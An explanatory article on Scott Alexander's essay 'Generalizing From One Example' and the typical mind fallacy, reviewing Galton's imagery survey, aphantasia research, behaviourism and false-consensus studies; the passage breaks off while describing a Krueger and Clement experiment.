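# Scott Alexander's "Generalizing From One Example" and the typical mind fallacy

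## The 2009 post and where its idea came from

The typical mind fallacy is the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. For example, a person who thinks in pictures assumes that everyone does and that anyone who denies it is confused or joking. The phrase became common in online writing about rationality after Scott Alexander published a short essay called *Generalizing From One Example* in April 2009 under the pen name Yvain. Alexander, who became a psychiatrist, is now better known for the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had started earlier that year for people who wanted to reason better and understand where human judgement goes wrong.

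### The argument of the post

Alexander begins with a story he heard from David Berman, his old philosophy professor. In the late nineteenth century, scholars disagreed about whether people really see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. This experience, which resembles perception of something that isn't there, is called mental imagery. Alexander at first thought nobody sane could have doubted that it was real, but Berman gave him a long list of eminent people who had. In Alexander's telling, the Victorian statistician Francis Galton ended the argument with a detailed survey. It found that some people had mental images and others had none, which meant that both sides had wrongly generalized from their own experience.

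From this, Alexander argues more broadly that minds differ in structure, and not only in what they know or want. We can observe only our own minds, so we use them as models for other people's. We ask how we would react, adjust for the differences we know about, and expect the other person to react that way. When they don't, we miss the difference in structure and think they are refusing to admit the obvious. "We tend to neglect the role of differently-built minds in disagreements", Alexander writes, and we blame perversity or confusion on the other side. If the other person protests, we take it as more stubbornness. He recommends trusting statistics about other people over the gut feeling that they must be like us.

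He then extends the argument from mental structure to personality, preferences and behaviour, and calls this broader version the typical psyche fallacy. His examples come from a school playground, a shared house, a classroom and dating. His last example concerns social circles. Alexander had read of a survey in which about two thirds of high school students had cheated on tests and about one third had shoplifted. He and his friends had done neither and knew nobody who had. He spent an afternoon looking for the flaw in the survey and found none.

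Alexander first called the post "The Typical Mind Fallacy". By the end he admitted that it had become less rigorous and had drifted from the formal idea, so he renamed it after a joke in Steven Brust's novel *Issola*, whose hero says that everyone generalizes from one example, or at least he does. The new title reflects his view that the errors all involve treating the one mind, psyche and social circle a person knows first-hand as typical. It fits the social circle only loosely, because a circle of friends supplies dozens of examples, though they are a poor sample. A survey can correct the impression they give, but a mental image is harder to check because only the person who has it can observe it. Evidence for one part of the argument therefore does not carry over to the others.

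### Who coined the phrase

Alexander attributes the phrase "typical mind fallacy" to Berman in the post's opening sentence, though readers often credit Alexander with it. Berman, an emeritus professor at Trinity College Dublin and an authority on the philosopher George Berkeley, uses the phrase as his own in an Irish Times interview, *Is your 'true self' a kind of ghost?*, where he spoke of "a mistake I call the typical mind fallacy". He said the idea began with a university teacher of his who could not form mental images.

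The idea goes back at least to 1890, when William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* that until very recently all philosophers had supposed "a typical human mind which all individual minds were like", and had laid down universal truths about "the Imagination" on that basis. James's view had changed because of work by Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 compared his own memory-pictures with other people's accounts of theirs and found great differences, and by Galton, who followed with his survey twenty years later. "There are imaginations, not 'The Imagination,'" James concluded. He did not always apply this conclusion himself. A few pages earlier, he generalized from his own mind when he rejected David Hume's view that ideas are exact copies of sense impressions, because "the slightest introspective glance will show to anyone" that it is false.

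Berman's wording is close to James's and probably owes something to it, although neither Alexander's post nor the interview mentions James. Berman certainly knew James's work. In *Experience, language, justification*, a review of Berman's *A Manual of Experimental Philosophy* (2009), Bertini writes that Berman counts James among the philosophers who treated personal experience as the direct way to truth.

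James also named a "psychologist's fallacy", in which a psychologist confuses his own standpoint with that of the mental state he is describing. He can make that mistake about a single mind, even his own, whereas the typical mind fallacy always involves assuming that other minds are like one's own.

### Philosophers and their own minds

Berman saw the fallacy mainly as a problem in his own field, philosophy. He thought philosophers built theories on what they found by introspection, and when critics looked inward and found something different, neither side considered that both reports might be true.

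His favourite case is the quarrel between John Locke and Berkeley over abstract ideas. Both men traced ideas to experience, but every triangle that anyone has seen has definite sides and angles, so they had to explain how a person thinks about triangles in general. Locke answered that the mind has a general idea of a triangle that is neither equilateral nor scalene "but all and none of these at once". Berkeley replied that he would not argue with anyone who had such an idea, and asked readers only to check whether they did. He thought people could use the idea of one particular triangle to think about all triangles, much as a geometer draws one line of one length to prove something about all lines.

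James thought it likely that differences in the sharpness of people's images had "something to do with keeping up" this dispute. Someone who pictures a triangle as a blur may well find Locke's description apt, while someone who pictures three crisp sides will find it absurd. In *Philosophical Counseling for Philosophers*, Berman (2008) proposes that attending to such differences can help settle the dispute. He also confesses to impairments in his own imagery and describes how they harmed his work.

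James gives the reason to stop at the weaker claim. He argues that a blurred picture is as much a single mental fact as a sharp one, and that using either to stand for a whole class takes a further act of mind. A person can mean all mankind while picturing one man in perfect detail. If he is right, knowing how vivid Locke's and Berkeley's images were would explain why each found the other so strange, but it would not show which of them was right about general thought.

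Nobody knows how vivid the empiricists' mental images were. Alexander reports that Berman took certain passages in Berkeley's biography to show that he was an eidetic imager, someone whose mental images are as clear and detailed as actual sight and who could, for example, count the stripes on an imagined tiger. Berman thought such a person would be drawn to Berkeley's doctrine that the universe consists of perceptions. Nigel Thomas, a theorist of imagery who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mental Imagery*, objects that there is no independent evidence that the empiricists differed in this way. Without it the reasoning is circular, because the doctrine is used to prove the vivid imagery that is supposed to explain it. The biographical passages could in principle provide independent evidence, but Alexander does not identify them.

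Berman applied the same explanation to consciousness. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels, and some philosophers deny that they exist. Berman suggested that these philosophers might lack easy access to their own qualia. Alexander names Gilbert Ryle, Daniel Dennett and the behaviourists as possible examples, each with a question mark.

In the Irish Times interview, Berman applies the thesis to the whole debate between dualists, who hold that mind and body are separate, and monists, who hold that only one kind of stuff exists. He believes that each is an inborn type. He asks people whether they can be aware of an object and, at the same moment, aware of being aware of it, and whether this shows them a simple, unitary self. Answering yes to both suggests that a person is a dualist. He classes Descartes and Berkeley as dualists, and Hume, Nietzsche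 and Dennett as monists. His evidence is thin, consisting of what philosophers wrote, conversations in which he decides who belongs to which type, and reports that the sense of being a self arrives suddenly in childhood, as his own did at six or seven. The philosophers' writings are weak evidence of an inborn type because someone who defends dualism will write like a dualist whatever his inner life is like.

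The *Manual* was a more careful attempt, in which Berman gave a small group instructions and collected their reports. One exercise was Berkeley's: put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in water at room temperature. Philosophers had long agreed that the same water would then feel warm to one hand and cold to the other. Bertini relates that Berman's participants instead reported different degrees of discomfort and no difference in heat. But the book also prints an objection by a critic, C. McGlynn, that two people may both say "warm" and mean different sensations. The opposite problem is just as serious, since two people may have the same experience but describe it so differently that they seem to have different kinds of mind.

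### Watson's images

John B. Watson looks like the ideal case for Berman, because a man without mental images might well talk as he did. Watson founded behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour and dominated the subject in America for decades. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) wrote that introspection "forms no essential part of" psychology's methods. In a long footnote he proposed to throw out imagery altogether and to explain thinking as slight movements of the larynx. He later dismissed people's reports of mental images as "sheer bunk".

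In 2007, Berman and William Lyons asked whether some personal incapacity had bolstered Watson's rejection of images, or whether the rejection was closer to "ideological blindness". In the second case, Watson would not belong on Berman's list, because a doctrine can lead someone with an ordinary mind to reject images.

The evidence in *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* (Thomas, 1989) favours doctrine as the explanation for Watson's rejection of imagery. In the footnote where he rejects it, Watson says that until a few years before he had thought his own images were as clear as things he actually saw. When he arrived at Johns Hopkins University in 1908, he taught from the manuals of Edward Titchener, a leading believer in images. Knight Dunlap, a junior colleague there, recalled Watson insisting that images were real and that he used them to design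 his apparatus. Watson later endorsed Dunlap's account as true. Watson also had a motive for changing his mind. By about 1910, the only obstacle to his treating the study of behaviour as the whole of psychology was psychologists' belief that people think mainly in images, which are not behaviour.

To explain the reversal, Thomas separates three questions that people run together:

- Do people have experiences like seeing when nothing is there to see?
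- Do those experiences do any work in thinking?
- Are they like pictures?

Thomas reads Plato as believing that mental images are like pictures and are unimportant or even bad. Thomas himself thinks they are important and not at all like pictures. Dunlap denied that mental pictures exist, but not that people have the experience they call imagery. On his theory, what people call a visual image is a set of faint sensations from muscles, such as those that move the eyes, which stands in for the absent object. Thomas suggests that Watson took this to mean that the experience doesn't occur, and adopted that view.

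If Thomas is right, the same confusion affects the story that opens Alexander's post. One of the scientists who answered Galton protested that only "by a figure of speech" could he call a recollection a mental image. Alexander would count him among the people without imagery, but Thomas thinks he had sensibly rejected inner pictures and then convinced himself that he didn't have the experience either. Critics similarly took Ryle for a non-imager because he attacked the picture theory, although he accepted that thought sometimes involves quasi-visual experience. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who defends the picture theory, once speculated that his chief opponent, Zenon Pylyshyn, might be one of the few people without imagery. Pylyshyn denied it. The idea of the typical mind fallacy is risky in such disputes because it lets one side treat the other's argument as merely a sign that they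 lack imagery.

Thomas's second argument is numerical. American psychologists neglected imagery from about 1920 to 1960. If their views had come from their inner lives, the profession would have had to recruit for decades from the 10 to 12 percent of people then counted as non-imagers, and then for some reason stop. Thomas later reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that he could find no objective basis for that figure and that another estimate was below 2 percent, which would make such recruitment even less believable. Most behaviourists avoided the topic of imagery rather than denying that it existed. B. F. Skinner, the most famous of them, described hearing music in his head, as Thomas notes in the encyclopedia's *The American Response*.

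The argument from numbers rules out private experience as the explanation for a whole profession, but it is weaker for Watson alone. By Thomas's own account, people's theories and the company they keep shape what they report about their imagery. If so, Watson's early claim to clear images, made in a profession that took images for granted, is as suspect as his later denial. A poor imager who had picked up the standard vocabulary might have made the same claim, then found no images on closer inspection. The remark about designing apparatus is evidence against this, but it comes from a colleague's 1932 memoir, more than twenty years after the event. Watson's theoretical motive is enough to explain his denial, so the case gives Berman no positive support, though it cannot show what Watson's imagery was like.

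Reisberg, Pearson and Kosslyn (2003) provide more direct evidence on whether people's imagery influences their theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that among people who knew little about the theory and evidence, those with more vivid imagery were more inclined to believe in inner pictures. Among people who knew more, the correlation disappeared. Inner experience may therefore influence people's first opinions, but study can apparently override that influence. This fits poorly with the idea of inborn philosophical types, although the finding concerns only inner pictures, not qualia or the self.

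Differences between minds can also be used to test a philosopher's claim without guessing what the philosopher's own mind was like. Hume claimed that nobody can think about dogs or triangles in general without an image of some particular dog or triangle. Uku Tooming and Roomet Jakapi, of the University of Tartu, argue in *Neuropsychologia* that people with aphantasia, who have little or no ability to form voluntary visual images, refute this claim because they typically manage abstract concepts such as justice or algebra without trouble. Hume's claim was about everyone, so a few clear exceptions are enough to disprove it.

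The argument depends on whether the exceptions are clear. In a 2026 Nautilus interview, *What a Picture of a Dog Has to Do with Reason*, Tooming said the most serious reply is that people with aphantasia may have images of which they are not conscious. He cited a recent experiment in which researchers tried to influence participants' imagery with cues, some consciously visible and some not. Neither kind had any effect on people with severe aphantasia, but nobody has yet replicated the experiment. Brain studies partly support the reply, since early visual areas become active when people with aphantasia attempt imagery tasks, though newer work suggests that the information there has a different format. Tooming said that even a complete success against Hume would leave Locke's position more or less unaffected. On his reading, Locke needed perception only as the starting point for abstract thought,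 and people with aphantasia perceive the world like anyone else.

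## Galton's imagery survey and what later research found

Alexander's evidence that minds differ in structure is Francis Galton's survey of mental imagery. In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Galton describes asking people to think of a definite object, such as that morning's breakfast table, and consider the picture that came to mind. He asked whether the image was dim or fairly clear, whether it was as bright as the real scene, whether all the objects were well defined at the same time, and whether the colours of the china, toast, mustard, meat or parsley were distinct and natural.

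Galton began with friends in science because he expected them to answer most accurately. To his astonishment, most protested that mental imagery was unknown to them and thought him "fanciful and fantastic" for taking the phrase literally. In general society, however, many men, even more women, and many children told him that they habitually saw distinct, coloured images. When he pretended not to believe them, they were surprised that anyone could doubt it.

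He then collected written answers more widely. The paper covers 100 men, at least half of them distinguished in science or other intellectual work, and 172 boys at Charterhouse, an English boarding school. Vividness has no unit of measurement, so Galton ranked the replies from most to least vivid. He then compared groups using the replies at matching positions, such as the middle or a quarter of the way from either end. The ranking depended on his judgement, and in a second article that year, *Mental Imagery*, he likened it to an examiner marking papers. For the men, he also used what he knew about them from other sources.

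The man Galton ranked first described his image as "Brilliant, distinct, never blotchy". The man in the middle of the ranking had a fairly clear image, perhaps half to two thirds as bright as the original. The man ranked last wrote, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it." The man in 89th place had only a dim image, yet he could list the split herrings, the broiled chickens and the pink flowers on the plates, and say where everyone had sat. Galton noticed that even men who said they had no images could describe scenes as if they saw them, and that some became painters of the rank of Royal Academicians.

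Galton admitted that the men were not a random sample. Many were scientists, some had replied because they had remarkable imagery and much to say about it, and some men without imagery had not bothered to reply. He considered the boys a better sample because their science master had collected answers from everyone in his classes.

### Errors in the post's account

Galton's paper mentions no existing debate about mental images, though Alexander says Galton settled one. Galton had believed that everyone understood "mental imagery" as he did, and he discovered the disagreement by asking. Fechner had already noticed that people's imagery differs, and the philosopher Alexander Bain replied to Galton in 1880 that people had known of such variations "at all times" (Phillips 2025, *Aphantasia reimagined*). The survey didn't end the argument either, since Watson was rejecting mental images a generation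 later.

The post also says that about five percent of people had perfect eidetic imagery and three percent had no images. Neither figure is in the paper. Galton ranked people without sorting them into types, so any percentage depends on where a reader sets the cutoffs. The top twelve men all described images roughly as bright or clear as the real scene, and about half a dozen at the bottom described no images or almost none. Even the boys ranked lowest for vividness reported a dim image.

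Galton didn't invent the standard deviation either. Carl Friedrich Gauss used an equivalent measure of error early in the nineteenth century, and Karl Pearson coined the term in the 1890s. Galton's statistical inventions included correlation and regression.

These mistakes do little to weaken Alexander's main point that each side disbelieved the other. Galton reports that the scientists thought people who reported mental images were making them up, and he compares the scientists to a colour-blind man who doesn't know he is colour-blind.

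### Do scientists lack mental images?

In a footnote, Alexander repeats Galton's claim that people without mental imagery are unusually common in science, and adds that he had heard of a challenge to it but couldn't access the study. Galton put the claim more strongly, saying there was "no doubt whatever" that scientific men as a class had feeble powers of visual representation. He suspected that abstract thinkers lost the ability through disuse.

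The psychologists Brewer and Schommer-Aikins tested this in 2006. They mailed Galton's instructions and two of his questions to 72 male professors of physics and chemistry at the University of Illinois. They received 35 usable replies and compared them with answers from 70 male undergraduates. None of the scientists reported a complete lack of imagery, and only 6 percent reported very weak images. The scientists' images were slightly less vivid than the students', but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

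Brewer and Schommer-Aikins also reexamined Galton's published replies. They estimated that 30 to 40 of his 100 men were scientists and counted at most seven men who reported no imagery. Even if all seven were scientists, most of the scientists in the sample had imagery. Galton had written that the men were "not very dissimilar" to the schoolboys. Brewer and Schommer-Aikins think a few striking early replies, perhaps from the astronomer John Herschel and the biologist George Romanes, settled his opinion, and that he never compared the scientists with the other men. If so, Galton treated a few friends as typical of all scientists, the same mistake Alexander describes in his example about social circles.

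The modern survey is too small to rule out a modest difference. If 1 to 4 percent of people lack mental images, a group of 35 should include one or two of them at most. Professors without images may also have been less likely to reply, as Galton's contemporaries were. Scientific American's *Many people don't see mental images* (2026) reports that aphantasia may be more common among people in scientific and technical jobs than among those in the arts.

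### Schwitzgebel's objection

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions the descriptions of imagery that Galton and his modern critics took more or less at face value. In *Galton's Other Folly* (2011), he argues that people's reports differ far more than their experiences do. He expects imagery to vary somewhat, as other abilities do, but doubts that among ordinary people it ranges from nothing to something as good as sight. If it did, people with the best imagery should outperform people with the worst on tasks where images help, by as much as a prodigy outperforms an ordinary person.

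Psychologists have looked for such differences for a century. Their usual tool is the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which David Marks published in 1973. People picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate sixteen details on a five-point scale, from no image to one as vivid as normal vision. In 1995, Stuart McKelvie reviewed the research, with a bibliography of more than 250 publications, and found no relationship between VVIQ scores and skill at mentally rotating shapes, and only an inconsistent one with visual memory.

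McKelvie did find strong relationships with a few other measures, including hypnotic suggestibility and how quickly people recognize incomplete figures. Schwitzgebel replies that most later studies failed to confirm the link with hypnosis and that all the evidence on incomplete figures came from one six-page article. He also suspects that the tests influence each other, because a student who has just claimed vivid imagery may try harder on the memory test that follows.

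Research on eidetic imagery was no more conclusive. Estimates of how many children have it ran from 0 to 100 percent, depending partly on the method. In 1979 Ralph Haber, who had led the more careful work on it, conceded that extensive research had found no consistent link between it and any cognitive, intellectual, neurological or emotional measure. Alexander's example of the tiger's stripes depends on very vivid images also being accurate, and this research found no reliable evidence that they are.

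Schwitzgebel thinks people's reports differ because they misjudge their own images. When he asked people how much of their house they could picture at once, or whether every part of the image had a colour before they thought about it, most became unsure at some point. He accepts that some of the variation comes from how people use words, as it may with the scientist who would speak of mental images only as a figure of speech. If either explanation accounted for the differing reports, they would not show that people's imagery differs, and Alexander would lose his best example.

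### Tests that don't rely on describing an image

Most research on aphantasia came after Schwitzgebel's chapter. It grew out of a case from 2003, when the neurologist Adam Zeman met a man who said he could no longer picture things in his mind after a heart procedure. After Zeman's team published the case in 2010, more than twenty people wrote to say they had never had mental images. The team surveyed them and introduced the word "aphantasia" in 2015.

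More self-reports could not answer Schwitzgebel's objection, so researchers looked for effects of imagery on perception and the body. One test uses binocular rivalry. When one eye sees green stripes and the other sees red, people see the patterns alternately, not blended. People who imagine the red stripes beforehand are usually more likely to see red first. Phillips reports that Keogh and Pearson (2018) found no such effect in people with aphantasia. Participants still have to say which pattern they see, but they don't have to judge how vivid an image is.

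Kay and colleagues (2022) measured pupils, which normally shrink when a person imagines something bright. The pupils of people with aphantasia did not shrink, but they did widen when there were more objects to imagine, which suggests that these people were making an effort. Wicken and colleagues (2021) measured sweating and found that people with aphantasia responded to frightening pictures but showed almost no response to frightening stories. Participants summarized the stories afterwards so that the researchers could check that they had read and understood them.

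An unusual way of using words would not explain all of these results. They are good evidence that some people lack something most people have, which supports Alexander's view of people who report no imagery. The evidence is weaker for claims of very vivid imagery. Pupils do tend to shrink more in people who report more vivid imagery, but this doesn't show that anyone's images are as good as sight.

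Schwarzkopf, Yu and colleagues (2026) defend the ratings as a robust measure in *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences*, even though nobody can compare their own images with another person's. In their surveys, people who gave higher ratings also reported more detailed images and more vivid dreams. This only partly answers Schwitzgebel, because all of these are self-reports. They also found that many people have a picture in mind without the sensation of seeing it. Such a person might choose the lowest answer on the VVIQ, that they only "know" they are thinking of the object, and so count as having aphantasia.

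Estimates of aphantasia's prevalence therefore depend on its definition. VVIQ totals run from 16 to 80. Some researchers count only people who score 16, while others include anyone who scores up to 32. The largest recent study, *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* (2024), combined scores from 9,063 people. It put aphantasia at 0.9 percent, weak imagery at a further 3.3 percent, and hyperphantasia (extremely vivid imagery) at 6.1 percent. The often-quoted figure of about 4 percent includes people with weak imagery.

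Alexander's three and five percent are not far from modern figures for the two extremes, although a high vividness score doesn't show that someone has eidetic imagery in his sense. People can also overestimate how much imagery varies. Phillips cites a survey by Blazhenkova and colleagues (2024) in which students estimated that about a third of the population has aphantasia and about half has hyperphantasia.

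### Absent, unconscious or partly preserved

People with aphantasia do surprisingly well on tasks that seem to require images. Pounder and colleagues (2022) found them as accurate as other people at mental rotation. Knight and colleagues (2022) designed a memory task to prevent participants from relying on words. They showed a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern, and asked for the angle of the stripes nine seconds later. People with aphantasia again did as well as everyone else.

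Schwitzgebel could take these results as a sign that people who report little or no imagery have ordinary images and misreport them. Scholz (2024) replies in *The Visualizer's Fallacy* that sceptics think the tasks need images only because they use images themselves, which would be a case of the typical mind fallacy. This also answers Schwitzgebel, because if people can do the tasks some other way, equal performance is no evidence of equal imagery. Schwitzgebel had anticipated part of this reply, and thought it would be strange if such a prominent mental ability made so little difference to what people can do.

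Imagery may make more difference to memory. The 2025 review *Missing images* finds that people with aphantasia recall fewer details of their own past. Phillips cautions that they may simply be more reluctant to report what they remember. In one study, people with aphantasia drew fewer objects from a scene they had been shown, but also added fewer that had not been in it.

The images may instead be unconscious, which Tooming saw as the most serious reply to his argument against Hume. Chang and colleagues found activity in the visual cortex of people with aphantasia as they tried to picture something, and UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) presents this as evidence of unconscious images. But unlike in people with typical imagery, the activity did not resemble the activity during seeing closely enough for a computer trained on one to recognize the other. A reply, *Absence of shared representation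 in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery in aphantasia* (2025), disputes the interpretation for that reason. The activity might not be an image, since even sounds can produce recognizable patterns in early visual areas. The neuroscientist Nadine Dijkstra told Live Science, in *People who can't 'see with their mind's eye' have different wiring in the brain*, that the study was small and its results "slightly contradictory" to other work.

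Giulia Cabbai and her colleagues found that visual cortex activity in people with aphantasia may depend on whether they are trying to visualize something, a result Cabbai calls "puzzling". When participants heard a dog bark, their visual cortex showed activity specific to dogs, although they reported seeing nothing. The researchers could no longer detect this dog-specific activity when they asked participants to visualize the dog.

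In a study of brain structure, Takamura and colleagues (2026) found no reliable differences in the early visual areas between people with lifelong aphantasia and others. They did find differences in frontotemporal and cingulate systems, which they link to integrating information and making it conscious. A 2026 study of brain injuries found that those causing aphantasia were connected to one region, the fusiform imagery node. The researchers say in Mass General Brigham's *Exploring the Neural Basis of Visual Imagination* that they don't yet know whether this region can produce images by itself. These results are compatible with people with aphantasia having unconscious images, but also with their brains never forming a complete image.

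Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, argues that unconscious imagery doesn't explain the rivalry, pupil and sweating results, because unconscious images should still have at least some of these effects. He proposes that most people with aphantasia lack images of how things look, such as their colour, but can still imagine where things are and how they would move. Some patients with brain damage have lost one of these abilities and kept the other. In the drawing study, people with aphantasia left out objects but placed the ones they drew as accurately as anyone else.

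This is the best explanation so far of why someone could rotate a shape in their mind but show no effect of imagery in the rivalry test. Researchers have not settled the matter, though. If Phillips is right, Alexander's single spectrum from no images to perfect ones is too simple, because a person could be poor at one kind of imagery and excellent at another.

### How different minds can be

Alexander's post links to *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such differences are limited because all humans must share the same complex mental machinery. This machinery needs many genes working together, and evolution builds it one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, selection will hardly favour B until most of the population has A. Yudkowsky gives the example of an ability that needs six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population.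 Only one person in a million would have all six, so the ability would almost never appear and selection could not spread the genes.

He allows for three kinds of inherited difference. People can have slightly different versions of the same parts, just as two birds can both have wings but one can have smoother feathers. A single mutation can disable a complex system. Men and women can also differ where selection has pushed the sexes in opposite directions.

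Aphantasia fits within these limits. Zeman's patient lost his imagery suddenly, so a person can lack imagery without having a differently designed brain. Aphantasia also seems partly genetic, since having a sibling with weak or absent imagery makes a person about ten times as likely to have it. Berman's idea that some philosophers have poor access to their own qualia would fit for the same reason. His idea that people are born dualists or monists would be harder to accept if each type needed its own complex mental machinery.

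The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had already argued, in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, that evolution produces both a universal human nature and the genetic differences between individuals. Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he allowed for too little variation between people. One commenter pointed out that gene B can still spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A, provided that B does no harm without it. Another suggested that selection may preserve rare personality types because they do well only while they are rare. A later LessWrong post, *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), draws on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

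Yudkowsky's argument concerns inherited machinery, so it doesn't limit the differences that learning, culture or injury can produce. It also doesn't imply that small genetic differences feel small to the people who have them. It does explain why people are usually right to assume that others feel joy, fear and anger, an assumption Yudkowsky compares to entering a room without checking it for oxygen.

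## When judging others by oneself goes wrong

If other people usually share our basic emotions, judging them by ourselves can't always be a mistake. *Generalizing From One Example* treats it as the normal way of dealing with people, provided we adjust for our differences. In Alexander's examples of the typical psyche fallacy, that adjustment failed.

As a very introverted boy, Scott Alexander suspected that the other children were out to get him. They kept interrupting his reading to drag him into rough games, and when he protested, they told him to stop reading and join in. He took them for bullies and found ways to hide from them or scare them off. Later he decided that both sides had made the same mistake. The other children enjoyed the games, so they assumed that he would too and that only shyness held him back. He would have interrupted someone's reading only to annoy them, so he assumed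 that the other children wanted to annoy him.

Alexander's second example is a noisy housemate. He can't sleep, study or concentrate when someone is loud, but when he asked her to keep it down, she told him he was oversensitive and should mellow out. She was very neat, and when she complained about his mess, he told her to mellow out too. It didn't occur to him that she might need tidiness as much as he needed quiet.

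Alexander's third example comes from his time as a schoolteacher. Plenty of data showed which teaching methods work, but he refused to use the ones he had hated as a pupil. He tried the creative lessons he would have loved, but they failed, and the methods that worked were close to the ones he had hated.

These people had very different information. The children had little reason to think a classmate might really prefer a book. The housemates had each other's word but didn't believe it. Alexander, as a teacher, had statistics and disregarded them, so his error is the clearest of the three. His lessons may still have failed for another reason, since creative teaching is hard for a beginner. He also doesn't report asking his old classmates what they had been thinking, so his account of their thinking is also a guess.

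### Why people adjust too little

Psychologists have described much the same process. Van Boven and his colleagues propose that people predict someone else's emotions in two steps, first estimating how they would react themselves and then adjusting for how the other person differs from them.

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) explain why the second step tends to fall short. On their account, people move away from their own view in small jumps and stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Usually a range of answers is plausible, so they stop at the edge nearest their own view.

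In one experiment, 70 students read stories about a man named Tom and then heard a message he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one story, Tom urges his friend to see a comedian and says how hilarious he is. Half the students had read that Tom loved the show, which made the message sincere, and half that he hated it, which made it sarcastic. The friend didn't know what Tom thought of the show. Some students judged what Tom meant, and others predicted how the friend would interpret the message.

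On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), students rated Tom's meaning 0.61 on average after the bad events and −0.52 after the good ones, a gap of 1.13. The friend heard the same recording either way, so the students predicting his reaction should have shown no gap, but their predictions differed by 0.61. They allowed for his ignorance of the events only about half as much as they should have.

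The other experiments support the idea of step-by-step adjustment. People took longer to say that someone else would see a thing differently than to say that he would see it the same way. They relied more on their own view under time pressure, and less when they had an incentive to be accurate.

However, the students knew exactly what the friend was missing and still adjusted too little. The children in the playground didn't know which difference to adjust for, so more careful thought might not have helped them. Epley and colleagues also expect people to rely less on themselves when judging close friends and family, whose views they already know, or groups that seem very unlike them, which they may already stereotype.

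### The false consensus effect

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) tested whether people think their own choices are common by asking 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each chose privately and then estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

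| Sign | Students who agreed | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Repent | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

Both groups thought that most students would choose as they had. But the students who agreed were nearly right overall, and those of them with the "Eat at Joe's" sign underestimated how common their choice was. The false consensus effect is the gap between the two groups' estimates. It shows that at least one group is wrong, but not that everyone overestimates how many people are like them.

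The effect varied with the topic. Ross and his colleagues also asked students about 34 of their own traits, habits and expectations, and on 32 of them the estimates differed in the predicted direction. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within ten years estimated that 63 percent of students shared that view, while those who didn't expect it estimated 35 percent. The estimates did not differ significantly for everyday activities such as playing tennis or watching television. Students may have had a better idea of how their friends spent their time than of what their friends expected from politics.

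The experiment is also relevant to Alexander's claim that we misread people who differ from us. The students rated the personalities of two supposed earlier participants, one who had worn the sign and one who had refused. Students who had themselves refused drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer than about the refuser, while those who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both.

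This supports only part of Alexander's account. He thinks people overlook the possibility that someone else has a different kind of mind. The students who refused readily believed that the sign-wearer had an unusual personality, but they didn't realize how common it was to agree to wear the sign. Alexander made a similar mistake when he attributed his housemate's neatness to "some weird quirk".

Some of the gap may come from how people imagine the situation, rather than from treating their own minds as typical. Ross and colleagues point out that people fill in missing details for themselves. A student who imagines jeering crowds will refuse the sign and expect others to refuse, while one who imagines an indifferent campus will accept it and expect others to accept, even if the two have very similar minds.

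### Dawes's objection

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the false consensus effect may not be an error, because a person's own choice is evidence about what other people choose. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain his reasoning with an urn of red and blue chips. Someone who draws a blue chip should expect more blue chips in the urn than someone who draws a red one should. Both are reasoning correctly, even though their estimates can't both be right.

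The size of the difference can be worked out. Suppose you have no idea how common a trait is, so that you think every share of the population from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This starting point is called a uniform prior. Then you meet one randomly chosen person who has the trait. Such a meeting is more likely if the trait is common, so each possible share *p* now gets a weight proportional to *p*. The average of the possible shares, weighted in this way, is

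∫ *p*² d*p* ÷ ∫ *p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In general, after finding the trait in *s* people out of *n*, the best estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It is as if you had started out having already met one person with the trait and one without.

If you know only about yourself, you are a sample of one. The correct estimate is then that 2/3 of people have a trait if you have it, and 1/3 if you don't. Two people who both reason correctly will differ by 33 points if only one of them has the trait. The gap in the sandwich-board experiment was 29 points, so on its own it is not evidence of bad reasoning.

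Suppose that both people learn about ten randomly chosen others, two of whom have the trait. The person with the trait has seen 3 cases in 11 and should estimate 4/13, or about 31 percent. The person without it has seen 2 in 11 and should estimate 3/13, or about 23 percent. The gap has fallen from 33 points to 8. With a thousand others, it would be about a tenth of a point. Alexander's own schooldays should have counted for roughly that much against data from a thousand pupils.

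On this view, it is reasonable to start from oneself, and the mistake is to keep giving oneself the same weight after learning about other people. But people rarely know as little about others as the uniform prior implies. The Stanford students had lived among other students and must have had some idea of what embarrassed their peers. The formula also treats each person as a random draw from the population, so people with good reason to think they are unusual should give their own case less weight.

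### Whether people learn from other people's answers

Krueger and Clement tested whether people do reduce the weight they give themselves. In their first experiment, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated how many people would agree with each. One group received a warning that explained the bias and asked them to be as accurate as possible. Another saw the true figure after every estimate, a third received both the warning and the figures, and a fourth received neither.

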